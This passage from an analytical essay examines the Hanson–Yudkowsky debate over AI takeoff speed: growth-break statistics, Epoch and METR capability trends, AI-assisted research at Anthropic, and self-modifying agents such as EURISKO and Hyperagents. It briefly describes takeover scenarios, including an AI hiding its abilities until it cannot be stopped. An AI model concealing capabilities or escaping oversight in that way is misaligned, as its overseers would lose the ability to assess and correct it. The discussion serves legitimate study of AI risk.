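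Philippon measured productivity and Hanson measured total output, so both could be right. But growth has sped up once since 1600 in Hanson's preferred model, twice in his other model and three times in Philippon's. Roodman's model has no separate speed-ups to count, because growth speeds up whenever the economy gets larger.

### Three speed-ups among dozens of new factors

The number matters because Hanson's case against a sudden explosion rests mainly on his count of three speed-ups among dozens of new factors. Suppose there were 40 such factors. Someone who knew nothing else about the next one would give it a chance of 3/40, or 7.5%, of causing a lasting speed-up. The odds are 3 to 37, or about 1 to 12. Evidence changes them by the rule

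new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if a speed-up is coming.

The forecaster starts with a 7.5% chance that the new factor will cause a speed-up. Raising that to 50% requires evidence that is about 12 times as likely if the factor will cause a speed-up as if it won't. Evidence that is only three times as likely raises the chance to about 20%.

The count depends on how finely the factors are divided, and it also gives each speed-up only one cause. If each speed-up needed four factors working together, such as crops, storage, permanent villages and specialised trades, then 12 of the 40 factors took part in one, or 30%. That is the better starting point for estimating whether AI will contribute to the next speed-up. The lower figure from the single-cause count is fairer for Yudkowsky's scenario, in which self-redesign causes the explosion almost unaided.

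Hanson wrote that one more factor is unlikely to cause an explosion unless it belongs to a tested category of factors that are unusually likely to do so. His own explanation of the three speed-ups suggests one such category. Suppose that all three involved a better way of sharing innovations, but only two of the other 37 factors did. A new factor of this kind would then have a 3 in 5 chance of causing a speed-up, eight times the original 3 in 40. These numbers are invented, but economic historians could try to find real ones by listing the factors and classifying them before looking at growth.

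Self-redesigning AI would not obviously belong in this category. A large population of AIs that copied skills from one another would be a strong candidate, but a lone machine that kept its improvements to itself looks more like UberTool.

Even if everyone agreed on the 40 factors, three successes would be too few to estimate the success rate precisely. By the usual statistical method, 3 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 1.6% to 20%. Patterns among the three are even weaker evidence. Hanson noted that the gains had spread more equally with each speed-up, but any three different values have a 1 in 6 chance of being in rising order by luck.

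The same goes for his doubling times. If the three past speed-ups of 152, 246 and 144 times came from one bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 95% range for the next doubling time would run from about three days to eight weeks. That forecast is still striking, but it relies on the 152, which compares brains with economies. With only the other two speed-ups, the range runs from about 50 minutes to 12 years.

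## Detecting a structural break in a growth series

Hanson, Roodman and Philippon studied overlapping economic records and disagreed about how many times growth had sped up. Statisticians would treat each proposed speed-up as a possible structural break, a change in the parameters that describe a data series, and test whether the data support it. Forecasters now test for structural breaks in AI test scores in the same way.

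### Testing a date fixed in advance

Analysts usually start by taking logarithms. Steady percentage growth then becomes a straight line, and its slope is the growth rate. Suppose the natural logarithm of an economy's output rises by these amounts, in hundredths, over 12 successive years:

3, 5, 1, 4, 2, 3, 5, 4, 7, 6, 5, 3.

These figures are close to the yearly growth rates in percent. They average 3 over the first six years, for a doubling time of about 23 years, and 5 over the last six, for a doubling time of about 14 years. Suppose also that a railway opened at the end of the sixth year and that, before seeing the figures, an economist decided to check whether growth changed then.

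Gregory Chow published a test for this situation in 1960. The economist fits one model to the whole series and adds up its squared errors, then does the same with separate models for the years before and after the date. Separate models always fit at least as well as a single one, so the test compares the improvement with the noise that remains:

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)].

S is the total squared error of the single model, S₁ and S₂ are the totals for the two separate models, n is the number of observations, and k is the number of parameters in each model. Here each model is an average, so k is 1. The single average of 4 leaves a squared error of 32, and the separate averages leave 10 each, so F is (32 − 20) / (20 / 10), or 6. If the underlying growth rate had never changed and the yearly fluctuations were independent and followed a bell curve, F would exceed 4.96 only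 5% of the time and 6 about 3.4% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the economist has found a break.

### Searching for the date

Now suppose there was no railway, and the economist picked the sixth year because growth looked faster afterwards. Nine dates leave at least two years on each side. The sixth year has the highest F of the nine, and the next highest is only 4.1. But the economist has had nine chances to find a large F by luck, so the chance that at least one reaches 6 could be as high as 9 × 3.4%, or about 31%. The true figure is lower because the nine tests use the same data, but it is well above 3.4%.

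In 1993, Donald Andrews calculated how large the highest F tends to be when an analyst searches a range of dates in a series with no break. For one parameter and a search over the middle 70% of a long series, the 5% threshold is about 8.7, compared with about 3.8 for a date fixed in advance. An F of 6 falls short of even the 10% threshold for a searched date, which is about 7.1. These thresholds are only a rough guide for a series as short as 12 years, but they show why the same data can be good evidence of a break if the analyst had a reason to fix the date in advance, such as a new railway, and poor evidence if the analyst found the date by searching.

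The search for a break has to leave out the ends of the series, because an average of a single year fits that year perfectly. If errors persist, so that one good year makes another more likely, a run of luck can look like a new growth rate, and the analyst needs a version of the test that allows for this persistence.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks in 1998. For each number of breaks, the analyst finds the break dates that minimise the total squared error. A series of 100 observations can be cut in three places in 156,849 ways, but it has only 5,050 possible segments, so a computer can calculate each segment's error once and then find the best combination. To choose the number of breaks, the analyst tests one break against none, then two against one, and stops when another break does not improve the fit enough. Economists could use this method to check Hanson's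 and Philippon's rival counts of speed-ups since 1600.

### A new trend or a new mechanism

These methods detect a change in the numbers, which may or may not come from a change in how the process works. The process can also change without a change in the numbers.

| Trend | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Unchanged | Savings that earn 4% a year, with all the interest reinvested |
| Steady | Changed | Moore's law through several types of hardware |
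| Broken | Unchanged | The combined revenue of two firms that each grow at a constant rate |
| Broken | Changed | The strength of Go programs when DeepMind introduced AlphaGo |

A trend can stay steady through a change of mechanism if one source of progress declines as another grows. Suppose people at a laboratory make 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 improvements in successive years as the easy ones run out, while its AI makes 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The total is ten every year, so nobody could tell from it that the AI makes most of the improvements by the fifth year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about a later round of the dispute, gives the larger example of British economic output, which rose along a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution.

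The opposite case is common in business figures. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share increased. The sum of Hanson's exponential curves speeds up in the same way when a faster one takes over. An analyst who fitted two straight lines to the logarithms of combined revenue could therefore find a break even though neither firm's growth rate had changed.

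A break is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of basic change Yudkowsky has in mind. Attributing a break to self-improvement requires evidence about how the improvements came about.

### Epoch AI's break in April 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known measure of AI progress in which researchers have reported a break. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in it because a single benchmark usually becomes too easy within one to three years. For Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the researchers took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. They then fitted a line with one bend:

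score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − d).

Here t is time and d is the date of the bend. The last term is zero until d, so the slope is b before that date and b + c after it. The researchers tried 5,000 dates, leaving out the earliest and latest tenth of the range, and chose the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by about 8.3 points a year before that date and about 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

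They compared the bent line with a straight one using two standard scores, AIC and BIC, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The bent line scored 43.6 on AIC and 47.0 on BIC, against 48.8 and 50.4 for the straight line. These differences imply that the bend cut the squared error by about 42%, which corresponds to an F statistic of about 10. That is above even Andrews's threshold of 8.7, but he calculated it for a somewhat different kind of break and assumed independent errors. The 17 successive records are not independent, since each has to beat the one before.

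The researchers also drew 2,000 random samples from their data, and the bent line had the better AIC in 90% of them and the better BIC in about 80%. The bend evidently does not depend on one or two models. But we can't learn from this how often a straight trend would look bent by luck, because every sample came from data that already contained the bend. The size and date of the bend are also uncertain, with 90% ranges of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

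Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. AI companies were also relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. But OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024, after every date in the range for the break. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on LessWrong, describes the same problem in METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can do. The faster trend starts around February or March 2024 and includes several models that are not reasoning models.

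The early date may result from the method, which forces the two lines to meet. Suppose the index had kept its old slope until September 2024, then jumped by three points and followed the new slope. The new line is steeper by 7.1 points a year, so if extended backwards it would cross the old one about five months before the jump, in April 2024. A fit that allows no jump would tend to put the bend near April, even though nothing happened then.

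Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allows for a jump in its comparison of eight curves. It fits each curve to the earlier data, predicts later results, then adds one more observation and repeats the process. The main comparison uses predictions for the next six months. On three of four measures (the Epoch index, METR's measure and an index of mathematics tests), the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and all other models. The reasoning models had a one-off advantage and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several smoothly accelerating curves also forecast well, so the data do not clearly distinguish a break from gradual acceleration.

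A single straight line best fit the fourth measure, WeirdML, although it too included reasoning models. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting companies have not focused on in training. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break. The three measures that accelerated mostly involve programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

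The evidence for faster progress on such tasks since 2024 is fairly strong. The cause of the speed-up is much less clear, because companies introduced three changes within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and intermediate reasoning. Human researchers made all three, so none of them requires AI to have sped up its own development.

### METR's doubling times

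METR's series is easier to interpret because its unit is time. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that the length of tasks AI models could complete with 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a hint of faster growth in 2024 rested on only six data points. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated this length for 14 models.

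| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later. A sudden speed-up would produce this pattern, but so would gradual acceleration. The periods also overlap, so comparing them is not a test for a break. The doubling time since 2019 also mixes two sets of tasks, because METR did not re-test the three earliest models.

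Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly around four months. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lowered the estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, citing METR's new figures and newly tested models that had continued the fast trend. Using METR's later results file, the writer Dror Poleg gives 188 days for the whole series and 129 since 2023. The 129-day figure nearly matches METR's 131 days for the same period. The 89 days METR reported in January covers a period that starts a year later, so the difference does not mean progress has slowed since then.

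When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimates changed even though the models had not. Estimated task length fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, while the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two sets measure slightly different trends.

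Measurements of the newest models are especially uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others would take. It put the task length for Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, lists a reading of about 17 hours from April 2026 and notes METR's warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This uncertainty would make it hard to tell whether there was a break among the latest models.

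### Anthropic's progress since October 2025

On 5 November 2026, METR reported a more recent acceleration at Anthropic, after spending about 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing its staff. According to Globaia, Anthropic's models had improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year since, on the company's own version of the Epoch index. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised its researchers.

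METR looked at the causes of the acceleration as well as the scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's researchers, who were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by helping people rather than doing research alone. This is more direct evidence of a feedback loop than a bend in a curve. But outsiders cannot check most of it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

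Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff using the company's latest internal model said in informal polls that they worked about 12 times as fast, but that METR considered the polls very weak evidence. METR also cautioned that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger than it is.

The result depends on which models go into the series. Adding other companies' models reduces the acceleration from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR thinks the lower figure is more accurate if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and has since been catching up, but too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. Zvi Mowshowitz also points out, in his commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that someone who leaves out unreleased models could see one step up at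 Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. An earlier analysis, *Over eight months of progress in two*, had suggested that this step might be temporary if it came from an unusually large training run.

One year of faster progress has several possible explanations, which imply very different future gains. Anthropic's models should gain about 15 points in the next year if they made a single leap and then returned to the old pace, or about 29 if the pace has permanently doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's estimate to mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Globaia's account, their model projects four to five years' worth of progress at the old pace, or 60 to 75 points, in 2027 if each gain speeds up the next. METR's data cannot yet distinguish a lasting rise in pace from a loop that keeps accelerating.

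Another break is less evident across the industry. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Globaia puts the best score at 174 in November 2026, 24 points above GPT-5's score in August 2025. That is about 19 points a year, but this rate depends heavily on one new model.

### The choice of metric

An analyst who can choose the scale after seeing the data can usually make a rising series look smooth or broken. Suppose a system scores 1, 2, 4, 8, 32 and 128 in successive years. The raw scores shoot up at the end. Their logarithms to base 2 are 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, which bend after the fourth year. The number of times the system has broken its own record rises by one every year. Any series that rises every year is straight on some scale like this, so finding such a scale doesn't show that there was no break.

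The difficulty affects METR's measure too. Suppose a task consists of many steps and a model has the same small chance of failing at each, with any failure ruining the task. The number of steps at which it succeeds half the time is

ln 0.5 / ln(1 − error rate).

If the error rate falls by two percentage points a year, from 10% to 2%, this number rises from 6.6 to 8.3, 11.2, 17.0 and 34.3. The first yearly increase is 26% and the last is 102%. On METR's kind of chart this would look like a sharp acceleration, although the error rate fell steadily. Real tasks are not this simple, and models can correct some of their mistakes, but the example shows that growth in task length can speed up without the underlying skill improving any faster.

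The units of the Epoch index are also partly conventional. Epoch AI fixes two models' scores at 130 and 150, and its statistical model sets the distances between the others. The index and METR's task lengths are not independent evidence of an acceleration in 2024, because both give a lot of weight to programming and similar work, which companies have deliberately trained their models to do.

Yudkowsky argues against people who expect gradual change that progress may look smooth afterwards to somebody who knows what to plot, but abrupt at the time by every measure people care about. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. This makes past smoothness less reassuring, but also makes Yudkowsky's view harder to test, because almost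 any smooth record is compatible with a later shock.

The best protection is to choose the measure, scale and threshold before seeing the results. Researchers can also report several measures together, as Epoch AI did when it included WeirdML, so that readers can see which ones show no break.

### Christiano's output test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test of this kind in 2018. He predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Output currently doubles about every 25 years, and doubling in four would require growth of about 19% a year. He reasoned that somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds one able to transform the economy, and that the slightly worse one should already be very valuable. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten.

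The test is whether output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. It measures warning time rather than smoothness, so two series in which the growth rate never falls can give different results. If output grows by 20% a year for four years, then by 50% and then by 100%, the prediction succeeds, because output reaches 2.07 times its starting level in the first four years. If annual growth is 3%, 3%, 10%, 30% and then 100%, the prediction fails, because output rises by only 52% in the four years before the one-year doubling.

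The result also doesn't show what caused the growth. Roodman's curve, which contains no break, would pass the test because its doublings shorten gradually enough for one of about four years to come well before one of less than a year. Hanson's forecast could fail. If a new sector doubled every 2.3 weeks and added its output to the old economy's, it would grow from 1% of the old economy's size to the same size in about 15 weeks. The result could then favour Yudkowsky over Hanson, even though growth had followed Hanson's forecast.

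Yudkowsky was willing to argue that no four-year doubling of output would come first, but he objected to using output as the measure. In 2021 he said he expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. Regulations might keep useful AI out of the economy for years. A capable AI might hide its abilities until it could no longer be stopped. There might also be a threshold, as with nuclear weapons, below which a nearly working design has almost none of the effect of a working one.

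World output is slow to reflect changes in a young industry. If AI companies produced 0.1% of world output and grew eightfold in a year, that growth would make the world economy only 0.7% larger. Statisticians could easily miss that among ordinary fluctuations.

Ordinary growth therefore cannot show whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right. A four-year doubling would support Christiano while people still had time to act on it. But if Yudkowsky is right, the test would confirm it only when it was too late to be useful. Measurements inside AI companies, like METR's at Anthropic, could give earlier evidence if the companies let outsiders see enough of the data.

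By November 2026, Christiano expected very rapid progress soon and thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. If output then began to double within a year, his 2018 prediction would probably fail. After three years of 3% growth, output would have to rise by 83% in the fourth to complete a four-year doubling in time.

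## What self-modifying systems and new architectures have done so far

Programs that change parts of themselves have existed since the late 1970s. They show which parts a program could usefully change, and whether one improvement led to the next. None has redesigned itself completely, so they can't settle the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began planning EURISKO at Stanford in 1976. His earlier program, AM, had started from set theory and rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers, according to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. But it eventually stopped making discoveries. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) blamed its heuristics, the rules of thumb it used to choose what to try next. AM could not invent the new heuristics it needed to explore the mathematical concepts it had invented. He therefore wanted a program that could study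 heuristics as another subject.

This was much harder than he expected. AM had worked by making small changes to code written in LISP, a programming language closely related to mathematics, so a small change to the code for one useful concept often produced another. The same kind of change to a heuristic almost always produced a useless or harmful rule. Lenat therefore split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, such as the conditions for using it and the action it recommended. Changing one part then usually gave a rule that at least made sense.

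EURISKO worked in eight areas, including chip design, number theory and the search for new heuristics. Its fleet designs for Traveller, a game of space combat, won a national competition two years in a row, even though the rules changed between them. It could also run out of tasks. It once gave Traveller its own task list, but the list kept shrinking, and days later the program merged it back into the list for games in general.

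In principle, EURISKO could rewrite nearly all the parts that carried out its search. Lenat had even stored the control code, which chose each topic, task and heuristic, in a form the program could edit. But he reported that edits to this code had "always resulted in bugs", which he attributed to the program's limited knowledge of programming and of learning. EURISKO did succeed at smaller repairs. Many times, its heuristics produced a rule whose preliminary check took longer than the full check it was meant to avoid, and the program could detect and correct this using its records of running times. EURISKO's protected level, the part it could not modify, was therefore very small, but the program lacked what Hanson called the wisdom to change itself usefully.

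Lenat decided that EURISKO stalled because it knew too little about the world. He moved on to Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that he originally intended as a source of knowledge for EURISKO. Hanson agreed, and wrote that the lesson of EURISKO was that architecture is overrated. Yudkowsky compared its improvements to bonds that pay little interest, since each one helped to find the next but not enough to keep the process going, though this comparison doesn't explain why they helped so little.

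Lenat's work on heuristics suggests another explanation. He designed his labelled parts so that small changes to the first heuristics would make sense. Small changes to the concepts EURISKO added later may not have made sense, and useful changes would then have become rarer as the program moved away from its starting point.

By 2023, Cyc contained about 25 million statements, according to its company, but it could do far less than language models, which had learned from ordinary text.

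### Agents that edit their own code

Language models have much of what Lenat thought EURISKO lacked, including a good grasp of programming. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent (a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code) and let the agent edit itself. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for a system like this, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

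The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each of the 80 rounds that followed, the system picked an agent from an archive of earlier ones, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studied the logs of its own tests, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. If the resulting agent could still edit code, the system tested it and added it to the archive.

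On SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. This suggests that part of the gain on those 50 tasks came from luck or from features that happened to suit them. The changes were sensible ones that a human programmer might have made. For example, the agent learned to edit individual lines instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts and choose the best.

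Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with the original agent making all the changes. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, so having improved agents make the later changes did help. They also tried removing the archive, so that each agent had to build on the latest version. Progress suffered because one bad change made the next improvement harder. The archive let the system recover from setbacks, and in the SWE-bench run the best agent's ancestors included two that did worse than their parents.

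The language model, the tests and the rules for choosing parents all stayed fixed, and how much the code changes helped depended heavily on the model. The search on SWE-bench had used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19% and the best agent scored 59.5%, a gain of about 40 points. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the same two agents scored 23% and 33%, a gain of 10 points.

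Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the gains would have continued in a longer run. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and was expensive. Their best agent matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had confirmed, but it fell short of the best commercial agents.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, came closer to self-improvement because some of its output helped to train later models. It uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best. Google DeepMind reported that one of its discoveries, a better way to schedule jobs in data centres, recovered on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another gave a 23% speedup to a calculation used in training Gemini, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

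The 23% speedup cut training time by only 1% because most of the work did not speed up, which is the same bottleneck that limited Engelbart's tools. If each further round of discoveries cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds. People also chose AlphaEvolve's problems and wrote the tests that scored its answers.

### Making the modifying procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a hand-written procedure, which no agent could edit, to turn test logs into instructions for the next change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single editable program containing both the part that performs tasks and the part that makes changes.

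The older system also relied on the fact that an agent that gets better at coding gets better at editing its own code. Getting better at writing poetry has no such effect, so an editable procedure should help most outside programming. The results fit this. On the full Polyglot coding benchmark, hyperagents gained only slightly more than the Darwin Gödel Machine, improving by 18 points (from 8.4% to 26.7%) compared with 16.5.

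Zhang and colleagues then tried two other tasks. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote the reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements during training. The table gives the median scores on tasks kept back for the final test.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
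| Hyperagents with the original modifying procedure kept fixed | 0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine as built for coding | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so some of the improvement came from learning that format. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted system is also small enough that it could be due to chance. But the hyperagents did this without hand adaptation, and they clearly beat the version whose modifying procedure could not change.

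A further experiment tested whether the hyperagents had become better at making improvements. The researchers took hyperagents that had developed on papers and robots, froze their modifying procedures, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a grader for mathematics olympiad solutions. The best graders scored 0.63, while those produced by the original procedure scored zero. Transferring only the modifying procedure gave 0.62, and transferring only the part that performs tasks gave 0.10. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from the modifying procedure.

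The hyperagents had added two useful features to that procedure, a record of past scores and a written memory. In one entry, a hyperagent wrote that its accuracy had fallen from 61% to 52% over two versions and that the latest version accepted 94% of papers. It wrote that it had overcorrected and planned to use stricter criteria. These additions made a large difference without changing the language model. They resemble writing and science, which Yudkowsky considered shallow changes.

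But the head start did not last through 200 rounds of self-modification on the mathematics task. Hyperagents with transferred procedures for improving reached 0.64 and those that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. The transferred procedures had sped up progress without clearly raising the level at which it stopped. The fixed language model may have set that limit, since a human-designed grader for the same task scored only 0.67.

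Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not change the language model, the tasks, the tests or the way the system chose parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes hyperagents and an earlier system, Gödel Agent, as "fully open-ended". That seems too generous, because people still decide what counts as an improvement.

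The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This could help with changes whose benefits appear late, like the two setbacks in the SWE-bench run. Live-SWE-Agent alters its own tools while working on a problem instead of between rounds.

### AI research inside AI companies

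The systems described so far were all built around a language model that somebody else had made. Companies also improve the underlying models, and they now use AI for much of this work.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these figures. Yet in that month's system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, the company found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

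These two findings are compatible. Suppose AI did 26% of the work people used to do and nothing else changed. People would finish the remaining 74% in 74% of the time, so progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to take on half of the work or speed up the rest as well. AI's share could also rise without important research getting any faster. If people led 74 projects as before and AI added 26 small ones that nobody would otherwise have done, AI would lead 26% of the total.

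Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's November report a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which is also less than a doubling. METR's uncertainty range includes much smaller values.

People also disagree about how to interpret the evidence from other companies. In "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" (September 2026), Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's models had shown no improvement on the company's real research tasks. A paper published the same month by more than 20 researchers included tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Both could be right, because Naam was describing what models had already done, while the extrapolations assume that a trend will continue.

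### How much the transformer contributed

Some changes to a model's design have mattered far more than anything the self-editing agents found. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the architecture today's language models use. It largely replaced the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which inventions had reduced the computing needed to train language models. They started from an earlier estimate that reaching a given level of performance took 22,000 times less computing in 2023 than in 2012. They trained small models with and without each invention and compared how much computing each model needed.

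Most of the inventions improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the transformer's, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold. Gains at Turchin's 30 levels might overlap in the same way.

The transformer stood out because its advantage grew with the amount of computing. To reach an easy target, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. This happens when the two designs improve at different rates. Suppose that the avoidable part of a model's error falls in proportion to C^(−a) for an LSTM and C^(−b) for a transformer, where C is the amount of computing. The transformer's advantage is then proportional to

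C^(1 − a/b).

If a were 0.06 and b were 0.08, this would be C^0.25, and the advantage would grow tenfold each time computing grew 10,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their measurements to the amount of computing that notable models used in 2023. At that scale, replacing LSTMs with early transformers multiplied efficiency by 352. Balancing model size and training data better multiplied it by another 3.7, and the remaining inventions together multiplied it by 2.6. The total gain is a factor of about 3,360, or 11.7 doublings, and the switch to transformers accounts for about 8.5 of these, or 72%.

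This share is very uncertain. The largest transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million adjustable parameters, and the 2023 figure is for over a million times as much computing as the smallest runs Gundlach and colleagues fitted. They also note that researchers have spent years learning how to enlarge transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used published results instead of new experiments and estimated that the transformer was worth a factor of only 7.2 (range 3.3 to 45.7), which would be about a fifth of all progress in algorithms over nine years. Gundlach and colleagues, however, cite this paper for a factor of 60. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

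If the result holds, a single change of architecture can look like years of steady invention. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern transformers, each trained with more computing power than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of a slightly simpler transformer. The apparent growth comes from training the same design with more computing power.

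This strengthens the suspicion that published estimates of r are too high for a laboratory whose computing power has stopped growing.

The result also makes Yudkowsky's AI in a basement less plausible. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that with a small amount of computing, about 10^16 operations, progress in algorithms may have been only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would have given. An AI that tested new designs on a small computer might also reject the best one, because that design's advantage could be tiny or even negative at that size. But the transformer supports Yudkowsky's view that a few changes of architecture can matter more than many small refinements.

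### AlphaGo Zero and human knowledge

In 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, but AlphaGo Zero did better without it after three days of learning. Yudkowsky soon claimed this as evidence against Hanson's view, which he understood to be that accumulated knowledge of this kind would prevent such rapid gains.

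Yudkowsky expected Hanson to reply that the real world is harder to learn than Go. He wrote that, in that case, people should write the assumption down and look out for evidence against it. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was very weak evidence, because his view had always been compatible with narrow tools improving quickly without much human knowledge.

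Hanson's answer is reasonable, though it also means that no success in a single game could be strong evidence against his view. AlphaGo Zero had unusual advantages that a program trying to learn biology or run a company would lack. The rules of Go specify exactly what each move does and who has won, so a program can play millions of games and score every one correctly.

AlphaGo Zero also didn't redesign itself. It adjusted the numbers in its neural network, but as the *Hyperagents* paper notes, people had designed its learning algorithm, which stayed the same throughout. AlphaGo Zero tested whether a good architecture can do without human knowledge, which the two men disagreed about, but not what happens when a system improves its own architecture.

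Later systems gave mixed evidence. DeepMind's player for the video game StarCraft II started by learning from human games. Language models depend even more on human knowledge, since they learn from a large share of everything people have written. But companies have added more reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned. These models start from human knowledge and go beyond it through practice, so neither man's view describes them completely.

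### Scoring the debate

In 2023, the LessWrong writer 1a3orn searched the Hanson and Yudkowsky book for predictions that events had since tested. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives verdicts on five fairly clear ones.

| Question | Yudkowsky expected | Hanson expected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
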